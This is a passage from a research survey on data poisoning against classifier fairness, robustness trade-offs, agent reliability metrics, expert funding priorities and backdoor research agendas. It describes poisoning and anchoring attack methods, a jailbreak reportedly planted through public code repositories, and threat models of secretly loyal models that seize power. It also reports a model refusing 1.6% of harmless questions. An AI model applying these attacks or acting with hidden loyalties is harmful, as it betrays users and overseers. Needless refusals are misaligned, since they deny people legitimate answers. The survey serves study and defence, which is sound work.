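
Solans and colleagues adapted data poisoning to make a classifier less fair. Their attack solves the same nested optimization problem as other poisoning attacks, but its score rises when the trained model gives unfavourable answers to the disadvantaged group and favourable ones to the other. The attacker starts with a real training example, flips its label, and follows the gradient to adjust its feature values, keeping each within the range found in the real data.

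The attack was tested on synthetic data and on the COMPAS records of 6,167 people. In both cases, poisoning made the models less fair and had a smaller effect on accuracy. An attacker without access to the target model could develop the poison on a substitute, but at poisoning levels above about 20% this version became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough to reveal the attack. Poison developed on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, also worked on several similar models but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

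Mehrabi and colleagues added two methods. Their influence attack uses poisoned data optimized to increase both the classifier's errors and the statistical link between a person's group and the decision, with a setting that controls the balance. The anchoring attack is simpler and needs no gradients. The attacker picks a real person and adds near-copies from the same group with the opposite label, which moves the boundary between "accept" and "reject" past that person and others like them. The influence attack damaged fairness the most. A strong poisoning attack designed only to reduce accuracy did much less damage to fairness, as Solans and colleagues had also found. Testing a model against ordinary poisoning therefore gives a developer little information about its resistance to attacks on fairness.

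*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) extended gradient-based poisoning to attack accuracy and fairness within one framework. Chan and Tong later retested the anchoring attack and proposed a stronger one. Their method trains a substitute model, finds people whose predicted outcome doesn't match their group, and adds copies of them labeled with the outcome that does. They prove that enough of this poisoned data makes naive Bayes, a simple classifier, decide by group alone.

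Each cell in the table gives the change in accuracy on COMPAS, then the change in the equalised odds difference, both in percentage points. For the anchoring attack, the researchers generated 100 candidate poison sets and kept either the one that best preserved accuracy or the one that caused the most unfairness.

| Model | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | Anchoring, chosen for unfairness | Chan and Tong's attack |
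|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −1.5, +13.2 | −6.5, +37.3 | −41.9, +77.5 |
| Logistic regression | −0.3, +33.6 | −13.4, +66.5 | −28.1, +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −1.3, −5.0 | −1.7, −3.6 | −30.6, +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.3, +3.4 | −5.5, +5.3 | −4.4, +15.9 |

The new attack causes the most unfairness and works on every model, but in three of the four cases it also makes the classifier much less accurate. An owner who monitored only accuracy would notice a drop of 28 points. The older attack on logistic regression is more worrying because it widened the gap in error rates by 33.6 points while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points.

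All these figures assume one poisoned example for every clean one, so the attacker supplied half of the training data. That is far more than an outsider could plausibly add to most datasets, though a dishonest data supplier could. The experiments also use small tabular datasets and simple classifiers, so they don't show how much poisoned data an attack on a language model would need.

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest two motives for attacking a model's fairness. A borrower might want to bias loan decisions in their own favour, and an opponent of a government agency might want to discredit the agency by making its model look unfair. They leave open whether existing defences against poisoning would stop such attacks.

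### Robust training and the harder classes

A defence can cause unequal harm too. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences below. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attack with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. Before adversarial training, it was 0% for all four classes shown.

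| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |

The defence reduced clean accuracy most for cats, by 23.5 points, and also protected them least. The average robust accuracy over all ten classes was 43.6%, which is not representative of either cats or cars. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with another network, photographs of house numbers, and randomised smoothing, so certified defences may have the same problem.

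They explain it with a model of two classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Suppose each image is a single number. The easy class is centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier makes the fewest errors with a boundary at about −0.78, where it misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard one.

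If an attacker can move any number by up to 1, preparing for the worst case is equivalent to moving each centre 1 towards the other, to −2 and 2, and the best boundary shifts to about −0.34. On clean inputs, the error rate falls to 0.4% for the easy class and rises to 4.7% for the hard one. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, so most of the change comes from errors shifting from the easy class to the hard one. This shows how robust training can affect classes unequally even with balanced data, though real photographs of cats may be hard to classify for other reasons too.

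To reduce the gap, Xu and colleagues adjusted training whenever a class's error exceeded the average by a set margin, either giving its errors more weight or training it against larger input changes. Combining the two raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% and its clean accuracy from 66.2% to 73.2%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while average robust accuracy rose by 3.7. Under attack, the worst class was still about 17 points below the average. Robust accuracy was measured only with PGD, so stronger attacks might lower it.

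Many methods try to even out robustness across classes by treating classes differently during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes methods that adjust the attack for each class, concentrate on whichever class is doing worst, or shift robustness between classes that look alike. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) argues that most such methods choose class weights by intuition or rules of thumb, with no guarantee that the weights are the best available. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives a theoretical bound on the worst class's robust error and trains the model to reduce a quantity in that bound. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the robustness gap between classes in any finished model without retraining or attacking it, which would let a buyer check someone else's model.

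This result concerns image classes such as cats and cars, which have no claim to equal treatment, so "fairness" slightly overstates it. Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that a robust face-recognition system could protect some ethnic groups better than others, but their experiments don't test it. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) comes closer. It combines adversarial training with fairness methods on data about people and reports error rates separately for Black and white people. The results on photographs still matter for safety, because a road-sign classifier with good average robustness could be easy to fool on stop signs.

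### What reliability means

A reliable model stays correct when someone repeats a question, rewords it or changes the conditions, and its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into measurements for agents, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. They run each task several times and score its consistency as

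(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of two agents with 80% accuracy, one that always solves the same eight tasks in ten scores 1, and one with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. The first is easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

One way to measure robustness is to divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy. The changes include rewordings, tools that fail and data in a different format. No attacker makes these changes, so this measure differs from robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack.

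An agent's confidence should be measured for both calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with results, so an agent that says it is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right is off by 20 points. Discrimination is the chance that the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure, which is again ROC-AUC. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

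Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and also tested five rewordings of it. Accuracy rose greatly across these models, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Calibration improved noticeably. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

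The quality of the tests affects these scores. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Removing those tasks made nearly all the agents look more predictable. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key is marked wrong and appears overconfident.

### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence on newer models comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that require the same skill. At least one of a panel of earlier models had failed each question, and at least three of four people had solved each original.

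Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times. Their strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. One wrong answer in six reduces this to 5/15, or a third, and the family's score is the product over its four questions. The last column below is a calculation for comparison. It shows what the strict score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

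| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Some drop was inevitable over 16 answers, but the comparison column shows that random errors would have caused a much larger one, so a model's mistakes cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

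Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision.

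Safeguards caused a small part of the unreliability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, always on harmless questions, and these refusals lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

The exam shows that a model can look nearly perfect on a standard test and still fail one in seven families of easy questions when it has to be right every time. It doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused failures. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time without tools, which is below the single-try score of the best models, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times.

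### What funders asked for

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation and Amazon each committed $10 million over three years to a programme dedicated to fairness. Their joint call for proposals covered bias, ways to reduce it, explanation and accountability. The broader AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, lists reliability, security and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In 2024, NIST started ARIA, an evaluation programme that combines tests of models, deliberate attempts to break them, and trials with ordinary users.

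DARPA, the defence research agency, seeks mathematical guarantees about when an AI system's abilities will hold up. Its AI Quantified programme pursues these because a benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on the next task. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, focuses on language models in its BENGAL programme ("Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations"). BENGAL covers biased and invented answers, leaks of sensitive information and poisoned sources, so it treats bias as one of several hazards for an intelligence analyst.

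Security and safety funders have also paid for some of the research. DARPA supported the work of Mehrabi and colleagues, and Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving helped support that of Rabanser and colleagues.

US federal policy on fairness changed sharply in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which had directed agencies to address discrimination by algorithms. In April, he ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, for which the four-fifths rule is a test, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The order changed federal enforcement but not the employment statute passed by Congress. Also in April, NSF began ending grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including some on diversity and inclusion.

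In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework. A separate order required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and guidance in December gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. This kind of neutrality concerns what a chatbot says about contested subjects, and doesn't require a company to check whether a screening tool rejects more qualified people from one group than from another. Work on reliability is easier to fund because it has no comparable political opponents.

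### One field or several

One reason to combine this work with security is that the two share mathematics. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change to an input. Some methods proposed in reply to Xu and colleagues minimise it for the worst class, and a strict reliability test measures performance on the worst of several rewordings. In each case, the average hides the failures that matter. The problems also interact, since poisoning can make a model unfair and a defence can shift errors onto the classes that were already hardest. Separate teams could each approve a model without noticing how the other's changes had affected it. Mehrabi and colleagues want the two fields to blend for similar reasons.

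Security teams start by assuming an attacker, but most unfairness arises without one. Biased arrest records would distort a classifier even if its training data were perfectly secure. Correcting this distortion requires knowledge of policing and law, data on people's group membership that a company may not hold, and a decision about which fairness measure to prioritise when two conflict. A team that specialises in adversarial examples has no particular skill in any of this. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks from their definition of reliability, and they warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

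If fairness research has to compete for funding within a security budget, projects that involve an attacker will tend to win, whether or not attackers cause most of the harm. A separate fairness budget avoids this problem, but a new government can easily cut it, as the events of 2025 show.

The case for combining fairness and reliability research with security research is strongest for measurement. A laboratory that tests a defence already has the model, the data and the attacks, so reporting results for each class or group and over repeated trials takes little extra work. Research on which measure of fairness suits a decision, and on whether the labels can be trusted, needs its own specialists and funding.

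## How experts rank these problems

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers where more money would help most among 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. The researchers' answers can help a funder choose between work on backdoors, jailbreaks and fairness. Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

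The survey's organizers invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written papers typical of each area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organizers multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

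O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The top area was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, with a score of 21.25, and six of the top ten involved evaluating dangerous capabilities. The areas closest to attacks on machine learning ranked lower. The last column below shows how far each of these would move in the ranking if one rater had scored it one point higher or lower on both questions.

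| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Rank after one rater's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 | 19 to 50 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 | 37 to 61 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 52 | 39 to 61 |
| Robustness to small crafted changes | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 | 56 to 71 |

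### How much four ratings show

Only four people rated each of these areas, so if one person changes a rating by one point, the average shifts by 0.25. A shift of that size could put poisoning and backdoors anywhere from the top quarter of the list to the bottom half. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of a four-person average is 1/√4, or 0.5, which equals the difference in importance between poisoning and small crafted changes. The top-ranked area's position is no more certain, since its perfect score for importance came from three people.

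Comparisons within a category may be slightly more reliable. Three of the four areas are in the "robustness" category, where the same four people probably rated everything. They gave 17.00 to "control mechanisms for untrusted models", which came 15th and includes monitoring a model that may have a backdoor. Specialists may have seen more promise in containing a suspect model than in cleaning it, though this is the opinion of only about four people.

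The wording of the questions also affected the ranking. Respondents rated the detection of modified models and poisoned data as more important than the other three areas in the table, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues list this area among nine that may need longer and larger programmes, so its 52nd place is not a reason for a funder with $100 million to avoid it.

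The survey closed before Souly and colleagues published the 250-document result and Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences for language models. Respondents who knew of those findings might have rated the problems as more important or less tractable.

All six fairness areas, and every area in the privacy, ethics and accountability categories, had too few ratings to rank. This doesn't show how valuable they are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that fairness and privacy may have been under-represented because a large share of the sample were machine learning academics. The definition of severe harm also fits fairness poorly, because a biased hiring tool can wrong many thousands of people without killing anyone.

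Robustness in vision systems is also missing from the ranking because too few people rated it. The survey listed it separately, under systems other than language models, so the 65th place for small crafted changes is a poor guide to the value of research on road-sign classifiers.

Some results are based on more ratings. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or unmeasured capabilities, giving it an average of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, with little disagreement. Several other areas of evaluation had at least 14 ratings. However, these raters chose the category because they knew it, and people tend to work on things they consider worthwhile, so their scores may be too high. The same bias weakens the finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal to funders.

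### A second panel with a different formula

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked 68 broader projects, including some on government policy. Its authors came from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations. They interviewed five experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

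The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about threats, setting permissions for AI agents, and confidential computing. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data while the model runs. The most cost-effective project was a public hub for security tools and guidance, although its importance score was only 8.75, compared with 46.89 for the deterrence strategy.

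Neither top ten includes poisoning or backdoors. Some listed projects could still help with them, such as protocols for auditing AI systems and standards for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Gekker and colleagues also mention poisoning among the threats to valuable AI systems. They call early research on poisoning and adversarial inputs "foundational", but say it assumed that models were narrow components doing limited tasks. That description fits work on image classifiers reasonably well, but not the recent experiments on coding agents, where a backdoor can run a program on the user's computer.

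The importance ranking is about as fragile as the survey's ranking. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The averages of the ten most important projects span only 11.7 points, so the tenth would move above the first if two raters made that change to its score.

The cost-effectiveness formula gives higher scores to neglected subjects. With importance and effort held constant, a project with nine existing efforts scores a fifth as much as a project with one. This makes sense if the existing efforts are succeeding, but the formula also counts efforts that fail, so failed defences would lower a new project's score as much as successful ones.

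Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing, which are both on the lists. The authors disclosed this, and RAND shared the disclosure with independent reviewers and asked them to check for bias. This was a sensible precaution, but the reviewers could not tell how a panel recruited through other networks would have voted.

The two panels used different methods but agreed on some points. Both rated confidential computing important but difficult, and both put oversight of AI agents near the top. O'Brien's respondents ranked agent monitoring fourth for promise, and Gekker's panel ranked permissions for agents third for importance. This agreement is better evidence than any single rank, although the groups were not completely separate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, gave feedback on the survey and co-wrote the agenda.

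Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes that the most important projects tend to need large institutions, government action or deep technical research. Respondents to the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* also saw the main defensive gaps as institutional, such as slow responses and poor coordination. When asked about threats to US national security in general, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI among the top three. This result offers little guidance on poisoning, because using AI to attack a country is a different problem from attacking an AI system.

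### Two broader agendas

The US National Science Foundation asked the National Academies to hold a meeting on research priorities in April 2026. The programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), has sessions on threat modelling, adapting ordinary security methods, agents and evaluation. Neither poisoning nor backdoors appears in a session title, although speakers could have raised either under threat modelling.

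One session was about what "AI security" means. Gekker's panel had a similar concern and ranked a standard vocabulary ninth for cost-effectiveness. Rankings are hard to compare while researchers disagree about which problems the term covers. The programme also shows only which topics the organisers considered worth discussing, not how they would rank them.

Casper and Mindermann (2026) were lead writers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The group singled out three developments as especially urgent: growing misuse, open-weight models that nearly match the best closed ones, and AI systems that undermine human oversight. Its priorities for agents included defences against prompt injection.

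Its section on training data is about removing harmful material, such as abuse images and instructions for biological weapons. Planted data is a different problem because the examples may look harmless. A filter for weapons instructions is not designed to catch the short, innocent answers that Draganov and colleagues used in Phantom Transfer. The section also calls for better ways to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. These could help with both problems, since an investigator who saw a backdoor work could look for the examples that created it.

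### What TrojAI left unfinished

TrojAI's researchers produced a much more specific list when the programme ended. They had not tested models for audio and speech, advanced reasoning models or agents, and had done little with language models above seven billion parameters. They had also mostly studied simple attacks. They wanted research on triggers designed to evade a known detector, on cryptographic backdoors, and on backdoors planted during instruction tuning or training on human preferences.

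The list's priorities for detection include methods that work on new kinds of model without extensive retuning and need few or no example models. One of the programme's more successful attempts at this trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compared the sizes of their weights. If the suspect model had a backdoor, it differed from its students in a way that a statistical test could detect. The researchers also wanted a theory of why some backdoors are harder to find than others, and detectors that explain their findings to people.

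For removing backdoors, the experts wanted methods with mathematical guarantees, and defences that stop a model from learning new triggers while it is in use. Guaranteed removal that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor first looks particularly valuable, because some backdoors are undetectable.

The list is useful to a researcher looking for a project, but it gives no costs or order of priority. It also leaves out searching a dataset for poison before training. Other researchers have since started working on some of the gaps. For example, Hu and colleagues studied backdoors in agents, and Khilar's method needs no collection of models with known histories.

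### Secret loyalties

Two proposals from 2026 treat poisoning as a central problem. IAPS's *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The most serious kind of subversion is a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards somebody's hidden goals in many situations without a trigger. Such a model has no backdoor in the usual sense, so trigger inversion would not detect it.

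IAPS recommends securing the systems used for training, auditing data and finished models, and monitoring models in use. It wants US intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure, and private security firms to try to poison leading models. It also wants new programmes at agencies such as DARPA and IARPA, including one on detecting subversion. That programme would continue some of TrojAI's work, but with attackers who may not use a trigger.

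According to IAPS, an attack of this type has already happened. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and in 2025 this let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Most discussions of web poisoning lack a confirmed case. This could be one, but confirming it would require showing that R1 learned the text in training rather than finding it through a web search.

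*AI Integrity* (2026) describes poisoning pretraining data as "spray and pray", because attackers cannot control whether their text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Graf and colleagues' estimate that few planted comments would reach the training data supports this view. The low odds may not deter attackers, though, since posting a few thousand comments takes few resources.

*AI Integrity* also argues that poison in post-training data is somewhat easier to detect because the trigger appears in plain text. This is true of simple backdoors but too optimistic for attacks like Phantom Transfer.

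Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, discusses in more detail which experiments to run. The worst case it considers is data poisoning at a company whose AI does nearly all of its AI research. A model secretly loyal to an attacker could pass that loyalty on to every later model there, and those models could eventually seize power for the attacker. The attacker might be an employee, a foreign state or a misaligned AI.

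The note divides research according to how well the company protects itself:

- Under Plan A, the company stops anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits each finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data.
- Under Plan B, it does the same without the record.
- Under Plan C, it only audits the models. The author suspects that this describes the leading companies.

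Forethought suggests giving about 55% of additional effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C, though these percentages are one author's guess. Plan A is the most likely to be in place by the time the danger is serious, but it leaves less risk to reduce. Plan B matters most if very capable AI arrives before companies have built the recording system. Under Plan C, an attacker could replace the model, and no machine learning technique would prevent that.

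The proposed experiments set a team of attackers against a team of defenders. The attackers first look for a way past a fixed set of defences, and then the defenders respond to a fixed attack. One proposed defence is for the model's owner to train ten passwords into the model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's unknown password. This might not work, because in *Sleeper Agents* adversarial training sometimes taught backdoored models to respond only to the exact trigger.

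Forethought concedes that these attacks become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. It argues for starting early because defences take time to develop and companies would need to begin recording their data well before that point. By design, the proposal barely covers criminals who poison a coding model to steal passwords, a threat that requires no further advance in AI.

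### Do real attackers need these attacks?

The agendas differ partly because researchers disagree about which attackers are worth studying. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected to the standard limit on how much an attacker may change an image, since few real attackers have to keep their changes too small to see. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker who is free to choose the input can also use an ordinary one that the model gets wrong.

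Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument from industry experience in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their evidence included the phishing pages also cited in NIST's guidance, whose makers used no mathematical optimisation. They argued that in practice an attacker faces a whole system, of which the model is one part, and will use whatever method is cheapest.

Researchers who defend the narrow problems answer that progress on them can be measured. If everyone uses the same images and the same limit on changes to them, defences can be compared and false claims are easier to expose. The small-change problem is also a minimum test, because an attacker who can make large changes can make small ones too. Rando and colleagues want to keep some narrow problems for this reason.

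Recent evidence mostly supports the critics' view of what attackers do now. Casper and Mindermann cite a study that invited the public to attack 19 AI models in commercial use and collected more than 60,000 successful exploits. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, people did better than the automated search. Criminals have also targeted programmers with a fake editor extension rather than a backdoored model. Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, better adoption of those methods would have helped more than a new defence.

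Gradient attacks used to require an expert, but in *Claudini*, agents automatically improved published methods. An attacker with an open-weight model could now leave much of the technical work to an agent. If so, attacks that nobody uses today may come into use, which makes it risky to drop them from the research agenda.

The criticism also fits some attacks better than others. Poisoning a language model often needs no gradients, because the attacker can write text that states the desired behaviour. If such an attack is unrealistic, the reason is the access it requires. An outsider can post comments on web pages, but supplying half of a company's fine-tuning data takes a dishonest contractor or a break-in.

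The defenders' claim about measurement mostly holds up. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has clearly risen since 2018, and anyone can check the figures. But the benchmark has flaws, and the gains carry over only partly to other kinds of changes to the inputs.

TrojAI's detectors had the same weakness. One simple detector did very well in one round but little better than chance in the next. A team could make clear progress within a round without getting much closer to a tool for checking models of unknown origin.

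Methods for testing defences have carried over from image classifiers to language models better than the defences have. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom had earlier broken defences for image classifiers, used the same adaptive approach on language models. This is probably the best argument for having studied the small-change problem, although it doesn't show that researchers would learn as much from another decade on the same benchmark.

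Gilmer's test also applies to secret loyalties. Forethought names plausible attackers and explains what they would gain, but it also says that swapping a deployed model for a disloyal one could be much easier than poisoning the training data. As in the stop-sign argument, a sensible attacker has little reason to attempt the harder attack until companies can rule out the easier one. DARPA's SABER exercises could provide evidence on this kind of choice for military vehicles, because the attacking team can choose between digital and physical methods.
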